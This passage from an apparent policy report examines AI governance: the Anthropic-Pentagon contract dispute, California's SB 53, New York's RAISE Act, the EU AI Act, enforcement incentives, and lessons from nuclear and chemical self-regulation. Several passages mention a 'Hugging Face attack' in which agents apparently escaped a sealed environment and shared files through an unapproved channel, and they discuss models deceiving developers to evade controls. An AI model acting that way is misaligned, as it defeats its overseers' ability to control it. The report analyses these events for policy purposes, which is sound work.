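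Michael also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. He said this raised concerns that the company might disable its software. Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in that operation, and the company did nothing to stop it. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues more generally that the military cannot plan properly if an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

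Anthropic gave a different reason for each restriction. It said that Claude was not reliable enough to attack people without human control. Suppliers often make technical judgements like this, as when an aircraft manufacturer sets a maximum load, and Anthropic knows more than the Pentagon about how Claude fails. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI makes it possible to monitor Americans in ways that existing law did not anticipate, so a use could be lawful only because Congress had not updated the law. That is a political judgement, which a company has no special authority to make. But the government is also poorly placed to insist that current law is enough, because surveillance law is supposed to restrain the government.

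The two sides agree on more than their rhetoric suggests. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. Amodei accepted that the military makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The strongest democratic argument therefore supports the Pentagon buying elsewhere, but gives much less support to banning unrelated business between Anthropic and other private companies.

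### What rival companies accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that many other suppliers had never raised the same concerns. Within hours of the ban, OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work. Elon Musk's xAI had reportedly accepted "all lawful use" a few days earlier, and Google followed in April. In May the Pentagon announced similar agreements with a group of companies that also included Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia. None of the full contracts is public, so the table relies on the excerpts OpenAI published and press reports about the others.

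| Company | Uses allowed | Stated limits | Who could block a forbidden use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (before the ban) | Anything its military usage policy did not prohibit | No mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare | Nobody at Anthropic, once it had delivered the model |
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans; no independent control of weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires a human | OpenAI, through its own filters and cleared staff |
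| Google | Any lawful government purpose | Not intended for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight | Apparently only the government, since Google has no veto and must adjust its filters on request |
| xAI | All lawful uses | None reported | Apparently only the government |

OpenAI's limit on weapons depends on existing rules, so much of it could disappear without OpenAI's consent if the Pentagon changed its policy on human control. The limit on surveillance is firmer, but OpenAI added it only after criticism of the first version, which Altman admitted the company had rushed. In a leaked staff memo, Amodei called OpenAI's technical safeguards "safety theater", though he was describing a competitor that had just taken over his customer. OpenAI's arrangement looks stronger than Anthropic's was in one respect. OpenAI said it would run its models on its own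 cloud systems with its own filters, so it may be able to refuse a request that Anthropic could never have seen.

That advantage may not last. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a presidential memo in June barred suppliers from disabling, degrading or modifying a model the armed forces depend on unless the government approves. A supplier that discovered a misuse might now need permission from the customer responsible for it before tightening its filters.

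OpenAI has not said whether its Safety and Security Committee reviewed the contract. The company has never explained what counts as a safety and security issue, so it could have treated the deal as an ordinary sale. If so, its strongest internal safeguard had no part in one of its most disputed decisions.

The Pentagon replaced Anthropic fairly quickly. Constantin reports that by September it had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other suppliers, and *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) describes officials fast-tracking the rest. Anthropic's restrictions now apply to almost none of the work they were written for. They may have influenced the terms OpenAI obtained, since the dispute drew attention to surveillance and autonomous weapons. But the military can now do at least some things with AI that Anthropic's terms prohibited.

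The government had less leverage where it had no good substitute for Anthropic's models. In April, Anthropic offered officials access to Mythos, its model with unusual hacking abilities, and the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using it. Lin counted this against the government, because it made little sense for officials to seek cybersecurity help from a company they considered a saboteur.

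### Purchasing terms that require safety

Governments sometimes use their buying power to demand safeguards, and the clearest example comes from the same dispute. Anthropic had to pass federal security reviews before it could sell Claude for sensitive work, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before approving it for use. The government can enforce these rules without a lawsuit, because a supplier that fails a review cannot make the sale. But the rules protect the buyer's data and operations, so a model could pass every test and still be dangerous when another customer uses it.

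Guidance issued by the White House budget office in April 2025 requires civilian agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it afterwards, and stop using systems that don't comply. Senior agency officials can waive these requirements, and the guidance does not apply to national security systems. It governs uses such as deciding who gets a benefit, and doesn't require a developer to follow its own safety framework or let outsiders test a model for dangerous capabilities.

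Later federal terms have had other aims. In December 2025 the budget office told agencies to require language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the civilian government, proposed a clause that would give agencies what the Pentagon had demanded, the right to use AI for any lawful purpose.

In California, by contrast, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials in March 2026 to draft certifications in which companies selling AI to the state would explain their protections against illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights violations. He also told officials to make their own assessment when the federal government labels a company a supply-chain risk. But the certifications would barely cover catastrophic risks.

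Canada requires federal departments to assess the effects of automated decision systems, including those they buy, before using them. The European Commission has published voluntary model contract clauses for public buyers of AI. Constantin notes that the European Union's AI Act exempts AI used only for military or national security purposes, so a European company that refused a military use would have to rely on its contract, as Anthropic did.

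In the most forceful known case of a government using its buying power to influence an AI company's safeguards, it tried to remove them. No government appears to have publicly cancelled a contract because a developer of advanced AI neglected its safety practices, though agencies may have rejected suppliers privately, and most of the rules are new.

### Who kept the restrictions in place?

Amodei negotiated for Anthropic and announced the refusal. There is no public record of a vote by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose appointees did not yet make up a majority of the board. The founders had not yet received the special share that now gives them just over half of the general vote. Many employees had joined Anthropic because they worried about AI, so some might have left if it had backed down, but none is publicly known to have threatened to resign. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief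 supporting Anthropic, although their employers were accepting looser terms.

Amodei refused before any court was involved. Lin's injunction later made it cheaper for Anthropic to persist, and a similar injunction might matter even more to a smaller company that could not survive a month of lost customers. The best explanation for his refusal is that the executives believed in the two restrictions and the company could afford the loss. On February 24, the day Hegseth set his deadline, the same executives published the new safety policy that dropped Anthropic's promise to pause. Their convictions protected some safeguards but not others, and no outsider could have predicted which from the company's documents.

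Anthropic could have changed the rule at any time by agreeing to different terms, as it did with most of its other restrictions. The Pentagon could not dismiss Amodei or Anthropic's directors, so it replaced Anthropic as a supplier. Only the Pentagon and its contractors were likely to see a breach. Anthropic could have withheld new models or sued a partner that broke the terms, but neither would have undone an attack or a surveillance programme, and under the September ruling withholding models might count as a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon would have faced very few consequences for breaking the restrictions, while Anthropic lost its military business by keeping them and ended up in two lawsuits that may last for years.

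## Laws that hold AI companies to their own safety policies

Only Anthropic's own contract terms protected the two restrictions that the Pentagon wanted removed. Legislators in California, New York and the European Union have tried to make another kind of company promise, the published safety framework, legally binding. Their laws require the largest AI developers to write, publish and follow a framework.

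The legislators mostly let developers decide which tests to run and which results should hold back a model. Companies know more than legislators about their own models, and a statute that listed particular tests would soon become outdated. Several developers also already had frameworks, which Williams and Freund describe as a foundation for all three laws.

### What each law requires

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
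|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Much the same companies | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Duties from August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice, depending on the harm |
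| Who enforces it | California's attorney general | New York's attorney general, alongside a new state oversight office | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a framework must cover ten matters, including how the company defines dangerous capabilities, whether it uses outside assessors, how it prevents theft of its models, and how it manages models that only its own staff use. The company must publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

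SB 53 covers catastrophic risks, defined as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion of damage, in one incident. Its definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. If someone steals a model or a developer loses control of one, the company must report it only if somebody is hurt or the catastrophe happens. The company must report a model that deceives its developer to get around controls even if no harm results, provided the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

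OpenAI may therefore have had no duty under SB 53 to report the Hugging Face attack. Nobody is known to have been hurt, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. California could argue that the agents deceived OpenAI, because they escaped a sealed environment and shared files through a channel nobody had approved. OpenAI could answer that exploiting a software flaw is not deception. The law is supposed to warn officials about AI that escapes its developer's control, but whether it covers the best-known case so far depends on the meaning of "deceptive", which is a serious weakness.

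The narrow definition was partly deliberate. A California Assembly analysis of the bill's amendments lists one that limits some categories of incident to those that cause harm. The same amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. New York's legislature passed a bill with fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations, and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that cut the fines by 90% and brought the law much closer to California's.

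The EU AI Act goes further because it sets a standard of its own. A provider must assess and reduce systemic risks whatever its framework promises, so a framework that is too weak can be evidence of a breach. The voluntary Code of Practice explains how to meet this duty. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, but Meta refused and has to show compliance another way. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself, and order companies to restrict, withdraw or recall them, whereas under SB 53 California's attorney general can only seek a fine.

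### Challenges from Washington

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. No court is publicly known to have blocked either state law since. Congress could override both more easily, since SB 53 includes a clause giving precedence to federal law.

SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity. A company whose framework ruled out a dangerous military use could therefore sign a Pentagon contract requiring that use, and California might be unable to object.

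OpenAI proposed replacing the state laws with a federal one in June 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology describes the plan as "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois measure into federal law, which would then override the states' own rules. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of their bipartisan Great American AI Act the same week. A single national rule would spare developers from following several slightly different ones and would cover companies in states that have no such law. But it could prevent California from raising its fines or closing the gap in its definition of an incident.

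In Europe, the delays debated since November 2025 mostly concern high-risk uses of AI, such as choosing whom to hire. The Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models took effect on schedule.

### Are the fines large enough to change a decision?

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, or about $185 million a day. California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, which is less than eight minutes of revenue at that rate.

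Suppose Anthropic's framework required it to hold back a new model for a month, and the delay would cost it 5% of that month's revenue, or $283 million. Suppose also that breaking the promise would cost it $150 million in lost staff and customers. (The 5% and the $150 million are invented.) A company keeps a costly promise when the cost of keeping it (*C*) is less than the expected fine for breaking it (*p* × *F*) plus the other losses from breaking it (*R*), or *C* < *p* × *F* + *R*. Anthropic would therefore keep this promise only if the expected fine were more than $133 million.

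| Maximum fine | Amount | Time to earn it | Chance of enforcement needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, one violation | $1 million | 8 minutes | No chance is high enough |
| New York, one repeat violation | $3 million | 23 minutes | No chance is high enough |
| EU, on Anthropic's 2025 revenue | Under $420 million | Under 2.3 days | Over 32% |
| EU, on its current annual rate | $2.04 billion | 11 days | About 7% |

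The table has two rows for the EU because the Commission calculates the maximum fine from the previous financial year's revenue. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $14 billion a year in February 2026, so its 2025 total must have been lower, and 3% of that total less than $420 million. A fast-growing company therefore faces a lower maximum fine relative to its current income.

California would have to prove at least 134 violations to reach $133 million, even if the company were certain to be caught. SB 53 does not specify how to count violations. If each day of a breach were a separate violation, the fines for a month-long breach would total at most about $30 million, still far too little. Restoring the original maximum of $10 million per violation would help much more, because 14 violations would then be enough.

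The state fines can still affect decisions when compliance costs little. If a risk summary takes $200,000 of staff time, and a company that skips it has a 30% chance of paying a $1 million fine, the expected fine is $300,000, so writing the summary costs less. SB 53 is therefore reasonably well designed to make companies publish documents and report incidents, but it gives them very little financial reason to delay a valuable model.

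A company officially found to have broken the law might also lose customers or find it harder to raise money, which would increase *R*. This effect could be larger than the fine, but only if customers and investors care about the finding.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first well-known allegation that a company had breached SB 53 came in February 2026, about five weeks after the law took effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that its own Preparedness Framework required. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI had treated as reaching the framework's High threshold for hacking.

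The dispute is about one entry in OpenAI's framework, which requires strong safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use of a model at that level inside the company. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous. It said the requirement was meant only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and that it had found no sign that this model could.

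The Midas Project's reading of the framework is more natural, because the list of required safeguards doesn't make long-range autonomy a condition. The other side can find support in the framework's description of the danger, which mentions hacking "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. SB 53 excuses misleading statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no similar exception for failing to follow a framework.

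OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. Only the attorney general, Rob Bonta, can sue for the fine, and he has not publicly brought a case over the model. In September, Not For Private Gain still listed the allegation as an open question. The allegation has remained unresolved for ten months because the group that found the alleged breach could not take it to court.

### OpenAI's two policies

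On May 28, 2026, OpenAI published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it calls its official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the one it keeps for the EU. The new policy omits the requirement at issue in the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint. OpenAI also needed a document for Europe before fines began in August, so the timing does not prove that it was trying to escape that requirement. But California will have a harder case if a similar dispute arises over a new model.

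OpenAI still calls the older Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and says that it includes practices beyond current legal requirements.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework (internal policy, April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (legal policy, May 2026) | Stricter policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Includes harm above 50 deaths or $1 billion | Legal |
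| Risks covered | Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, self-improving AI | Adds nuclear and radiological weapons, manipulation and wider loss of control | Legal, though its manipulation section sets no thresholds |
| Most dangerous models | Halt development until OpenAI has specified safeguards | Do not release until risk is acceptable | Internal |
| Models used only by staff | Covers major new agents, with extra safeguards for the most capable | Covers them "in some cases" | Internal |
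| Outside testing | OpenAI will arrange it if it thinks a release warrants it and testers are available | OpenAI "may solicit" outside input | Internal, slightly |
| Safety Advisory Group | Assesses whether safeguards are sufficient | Gives recommendations "as available and appropriate" | Internal |
| Careless rivals | OpenAI may lower its safeguards under certain conditions | No such exception | Legal |
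| Changes to the policy | Executives decide | Safety committee sees material changes; OpenAI publishes its reasons within 30 days | Legal |

Not For Private Gain oversimplifies when it calls the new legal policy a "watered-down version" of the older internal one. The legal policy covers smaller disasters and more kinds of risk, and it has no exception for careless rivals. The group also overstates how firm the internal policy is on outside testing, since OpenAI decides when a release needs outside testers. But the group is right that the legal policy is weaker on halting development and on models that only staff use. These are probably the most important differences, because a halt is the most expensive thing either policy could require, and the models that attacked Hugging Face had not been released.

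OpenAI judged that Astra had met the Critical threshold for hacking ability in its internal policy. The legal policy describes its highest level of hacking ability in almost the same words, but only the internal policy, which carries no legal penalty, requires OpenAI to halt development at that point. If OpenAI had carried on at full speed in August, it would have broken its internal policy, but California would have struggled to show that it had broken the legal one.

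Anthropic also has two documents. Williams and Freund note that it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties. Anthropic therefore wrote that framework for regulators to enforce, not the Responsible Scaling Policy, which contained the promise to pause.

Even a company with one document could reduce its legal exposure by changing it. SB 53 lets a developer rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. In February 2026, Anthropic published both when it dropped its promise to pause. If that promise had been in its legal framework, SB 53 would still have allowed the change.

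### Can a weaker promise bind a company more?

A company that can be fined for breaking a promise has a reason to promise only what it is sure to do. This may not be bad, because a modest promise with a real chance of a fine could affect more decisions than an ambitious one that no outsider can enforce.

OpenAI's record gives this argument some support. No outsider could penalise it for letting its internal policy go out of date. In the legal policy, however, it promises an assessment every 12 months and could be fined for missing one, which gives it a reason to keep to the schedule. Williams and Freund make a related point about Anthropic, arguing that honesty about constraints is better than retaining commitments a company won't follow in practice.

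The argument works well for reviews, reports and other duties that appear in both policies, but not for the duty to halt development. The legal policy leaves that duty out, so raising the fine for breaking the legal policy would not enforce it. The ambitious internal policy, not the legal one, called for a slowdown over Astra, and OpenAI did slow down.

SB 53 partly closes this gap by forbidding materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, including statements made outside the framework the law requires. If OpenAI told the public that it would halt work on a Critical model while secretly planning to continue, Bonta could treat the statement as a violation. He would have to show that it was misleading when OpenAI made it, or that nobody could reasonably have believed it. A company that meant its statement and later changed its mind would probably not be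 liable.

The EU's AI Act handles this better because it requires providers to reduce systemic risks even if their own frameworks promise little. The Code of Practice also requires signatories to give the AI Office their full framework, which may be stricter than the published summary. But the AI Office still has to decide how much safety is enough, and it has much less experience with these models than the companies do.

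### Enforcement so far

No fines are publicly known under SB 53 or the EU's rules for general-purpose models, and the RAISE Act has not yet taken effect. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) mentions that the Attorney General's office is monitoring the whole AI industry's compliance with California law. But when Bonta sued OpenAI in November, he cited the state's older unfair competition and public nuisance laws in the complaint's title, rather than SB 53.

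SB 53 could still help such a case, because it leaves remedies under other laws intact. Bonta could argue that breaking a published framework is an unlawful practice that a judge should stop under the unfair competition law. If courts agreed, the $1 million limit would matter much less.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has been the most active federal agency, although it has no role under the state acts. It sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents on October 14, 2026, according to Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) relays that each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. The FTC also planned to send demands to other AI organisations.

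The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC wants to compare what the companies told customers with what they did. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception. Instead, it negotiates or wins an order, often lasting 20 years, and can seek more than $50,000 for each later violation. In 2019, Facebook paid $5 billion, about 9% of its revenue the year before, for breaking an earlier privacy order. An FTC order that required an AI company to follow its safety policies could therefore be a much stronger threat than SB 53, but the FTC would first have to catch the company misleading people.

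On October 26, the day Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors, the FTC demanded testimony from the company's executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Less than four weeks later, Anthropic sold those shares above its initial price range. Investors may have expected the inquiry to end without serious consequences, or been too interested in the company's growth to care. Either way, the case gives little reason to think that an open investigation alone does much to raise *R*.

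### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The administration calls all AI "super intelligence." Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* describes the accord's commitments as nonbinding.

Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. They are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

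The companies had a large part in writing the commitments. Duball cites a Semafor report that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, circulated a first version before the chief executives met Trump. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said that developers would have to make the commitments "more specific". Until they do, an auditor could find it hard to tell whether a company has failed to meet them.

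There is no known fine or loss of permission for a company that misses a deadline. The FTC could act against a company that falsely told customers it had passed an audit, as it could for any other false advertising claim. The administration could also punish a company informally, and its treatment of Anthropic in February suggests that it might. But such pressure depends on what officials want, and in February they wanted fewer restrictions.

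Even so, the accord could give outsiders better access than SB 53 does. SB 53 requires a developer to describe its approach to outside assessment but does not require it to hire an assessor. If the accord's auditors can see internal records and publish what they find, they could reveal breaches that an attorney general would otherwise miss. But a company that chooses and pays its own auditor may prefer a lenient one, and the accord has no regulator to discipline bad auditors.

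### Proposals for a licence

None of these laws requires a developer to get permission from California, New York or the European Commission before it trains or releases a model. The Commission's power to withdraw a model comes closest to licensing, but the Commission can use it only after deciding that something is wrong.

Sam Altman told the US Senate in May 2023 that he favoured a new agency to license the most capable AI systems. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a similar measure in September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before releasing an advanced model. A company that ignored the rule would pay at least $1 million a day. That minimum is about 0.5% of Anthropic's daily revenue, so stopping a company that was determined to go ahead would require higher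 fines or a court order. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

OpenAI's more recent proposals are less definite. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company asks governments to set safety and security requirements and to strengthen public institutions that test models before release. Its summary of these aims does not say that a failed test should block a release. In another post, Altman, Brockman and OpenAI called for developers to show that their safeguards work before passing agreed capability limits. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. The proposal does not specify the threshold or what a developer would have to do to pass.

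A shared rule of this kind would address Anthropic's objection that a company that pauses alone falls behind. It would amount to licensing only if someone outside the companies could refuse permission. Opponents of licensing argue that it would protect today's largest developers from new competitors and that officials know too little to judge the models. The second objection also applies to the EU's law, which already relies on officials to judge whether a company has reduced its risks enough.

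### Who holds which power?

All three laws let a company change its own framework. In California it must publish its reasons, while in Europe it must also keep meeting the Act's separate standard. A company cannot change the statutes themselves, though OpenAI is openly trying to influence their federal replacement.

Companies also cannot dismiss an attorney general or the Commission's staff, but those officials depend on information from employees, who can be fired. SB 53 protects staff who manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous reporting channel.

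SB 53's list of protected recipients does not include private safety evaluators, so an employee who takes a concern to one instead of a public official may have no protection under the law. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with outside evaluators. Duball reports that one of them had been OpenAI's contact with two such groups, METR and Redwood Research, during reviews of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information, which they dispute.

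California officials receive incident reports and internal risk summaries that are exempt from public records requests. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of incidents that shows how many it reviewed but not which companies were responsible. Outsiders can compare a company's framework with its public conduct, as the Midas Project did, but they may never learn about a breach that happens during internal testing.

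Only the attorney general can seek a fine under SB 53, and a court could impose one without stopping the conduct. The European Commission can order a model off the market, and it could fine a company the size of Anthropic hundreds of millions of dollars now and perhaps billions later. It has had these powers for four months and has not publicly used them against a developer of a general-purpose model.

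## Licensed and self-policed industries: nuclear power, chemicals, aircraft and banking

Proposals to license AI developers have not yet become law, so evidence on licensing must come from older industries. American officials have licensed reactors, aircraft designs and banks for decades. Chemical companies set up a shared safety programme that almost nobody outside the industry enforced.

### The nuclear industry's own inspectors

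In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission urged the industry to police itself as well as obey the government, and that December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Most of its directors are chief executives of the utilities whose plants it grades, but no single utility can dismiss its inspectors.

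The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO in 2011 as a possible model for oil companies. It found that about 20 people inspected each plant every two years, many of them on loan from other utilities. They spent two weeks at the plant and several more preparing and writing up their findings. INPO then graded the plant from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, its president told the chief executives every plant's grade at a private meeting, and anyone whose plant had received a 4 had to explain why on the spot.

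The industry's mutual insurer also charges less for plants with top INPO grades, and it would probably reconsider covering a utility that left INPO. INPO can match industry salaries, which government agencies usually cannot, so it can hire people who know as much as those they inspect.

But INPO cannot order a utility to do anything. That power belongs to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that issues licences and can fine a utility or close a plant. *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), by Congress's auditor, the GAO, reported that NRC inspectors had to read INPO's reports but could not keep copies or base regulatory action on them. It also found no evidence that the NRC was relying on INPO instead of its own inspections.

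One drawback of the arrangement was that INPO's reports are confidential. In about 12 cases over two years, the NRC decided not to issue a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. INPO officials told GAO that publicity would make utilities defensive and less candid. Their explanation is plausible, but confidentiality means the public has to trust that somebody acts on the private warnings.

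### Two years of warnings at Peach Bottom

The Philadelphia Electric Company, which ran the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, did not act on warnings from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO's president, Zack Pate, listed the warnings in a January 1988 letter to a committee of the company's board. The company's president forwarded the letter to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (Austin 1988).

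In December 1984, INPO's inspectors found that the plant's performance was declining and told the company's top two executives. They returned a year later and gave the plant the lowest grade. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low", wrote again after the executives responded defensively, and met them privately in April 1986. That autumn the inspectors raised the grade to 4.

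The NRC was pressing the company too. One of its inspectors had seen an operator apparently asleep in June 1985, and by June 1986 the agency had issued three fines for violations involving staff errors and proposed a fourth. The company responded by starting two improvement programmes and putting the manager of its better plant in charge of both. In late 1986 it also hired six General Electric engineers to work alongside the operators and make them more professional.

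The operators resented the engineers. According to Pate, the engineers told the company's managers what they were seeing and, when that had no effect, went to the NRC. On March 31, 1987, a week after receiving new information about sleeping operators, the NRC ordered the company to shut the plant down. Witnesses later told the company's investigators that operators had played video games and held rubber-band fights on duty, and that everyone in the control room had once been asleep at the same time.

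The National Commission credits INPO's concerns with prompting the shutdown. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) instead cites the reports of sleeping operators and managers' failure to act on them. The NRC's version is more convincing because the shutdown was the NRC's own decision, and Pate also gave the credit to the engineers. So it was six contractors who revealed how bad the night shifts were, after INPO's and the NRC's inspections had failed to do so.

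### What changed after the shutdown

In August 1987 the company sent the NRC a recovery plan that mostly blamed the plant's managers and operators. That month INPO told the board committee that the company's basic approach had not changed, and in September INPO again gave the plant the lowest grade. In October the NRC stopped reviewing the plan until the company revised it. The company then reorganised, but largely by moving the same managers into new jobs.

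In his January letter Pate called the operators' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He complained that nobody at headquarters appeared to have faced consequences for it, and asked the company to send copies of the letter to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. Austin resigned on February 3, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert (2019). The company had also begun hiring outsiders, including a veteran of the Navy's nuclear programme to run the site. The company submitted a full plan in April 1988, after what the NRC called "considerable prodding" by the agency and others. The NRC accepted the plan that October and voted in April 1989 to let the plant restart.

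INPO had warned the company for more than two years without getting its leaders replaced. After the NRC closed Peach Bottom, the president resigned about three weeks after a single INPO letter. The comparison is imperfect because the shutdown had already discredited the executives and the last letter was much harsher than the earlier ones. But the NRC's order clearly made INPO's advice harder to ignore, since the company could not sell electricity from the plant until it had satisfied the agency.

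The shutdown cost the company about $250 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. That included its share of a $1.25 million fine, the largest in the NRC's history. The total averages about $10 million a month over the 25-month shutdown, so the fine equaled the cost of roughly four days of closure.

In December 1987, even after the shutdown, the company refused to show the records of its internal investigation to INPO. It relented only after Pate insisted that a safety organisation had a right to know the facts.

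Pate also warned the company against adding too many overseers. Its recovery plans included extra quality inspectors, an expanded review board and outside advisers to a new committee of directors. He thought some were necessary but that together they would weaken the managers who were supposed to be responsible for safety. An AI company could make the same mistake if its engineers came to think of safety as the committee's job.

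The National Commission concluded that INPO appears to have helped make nuclear plants safer. As of 2011, INPO had not given any plant a 5, its worst rating, since the late 1980s, and emergency reactor shutdowns had become much rarer. It is hard to say how much of this was due to INPO, because the NRC was inspecting the same plants throughout.

### Chemical companies without an enforcer

The chemical industry's programme, Responsible Care, also followed a disaster, the 1984 leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people and led the public to distrust chemical companies in general. The main American trade association adopted the programme in the late 1980s and made it a condition of membership. Members promised to follow more than 100 management practices, but each set its own targets and assessed its own progress. A director of the association said it relied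 on persuading members to comply and did not force them.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether this was enough. The study followed 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. By 1996, 160 of the companies were members, and those 160 owned about a third of the plants.

The companies had to report their toxic emissions to the government, but a pound of one chemical can be far more harmful than a pound of another. King and Lenox therefore gave each plant a score:

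*E* = Σ *w* × *e*

Here *e* is the number of pounds of a chemical that the plant released, *w* is a weight for its toxicity, and Σ sums the results over 246 chemicals. The weight is 1 divided by the smallest spill, in pounds, that a company must report to the authorities. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol. A plant that released 3 pounds of arsenic and 10,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol would score 3 + 2 = 5.

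Next, they estimated each plant's expected score from its size, its branch of the industry and the year, and measured how far its actual score was above or below that. This stopped a large plant from looking badly run just because it was large.

Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members. In the simplest comparison, members then improved more slowly than non-members. A stricter comparison that controlled for lasting differences between companies found no statistically significant difference, but few companies joined or left during the study, so it had little data on the effect of membership. The study is therefore good evidence that the programme did not speed up members' improvement, but weak evidence that it slowed them down.

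Total emissions, weighted for toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period. Lenox attributed the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and greater efficiency, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Non-members began improving faster after 1990 but members did not, possibly because campaigners and officials paid more attention to companies outside the programme. If so, membership partly protected companies from scrutiny.

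In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to the others after the industry created the programme. So the programme seems to have protected the industry's reputation even though it did not make members cut pollution faster.

Its effect on accidents may have been better. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69%. Using a second method, they estimated that it prevented only 0.66. The larger estimate assumes that pressure from pollution regulators affected whether a company joined but not how many accidents it had. That is debatable, since a company under pressure over pollution may also become more careful in general.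 Members may have had more reason to take the advice on accidents than on emissions, because an explosion can destroy a company's own plant, while its neighbours bear most of the harm from its emissions.

### Did outside certification help?

From 2005 the association required members to have independent auditors certify their management systems. This looks like the outside check that King and Lenox had recommended. Two later studies found no clear benefit from it. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, examined 1,136 plants and found no statistically significant effect of certification on accidents.

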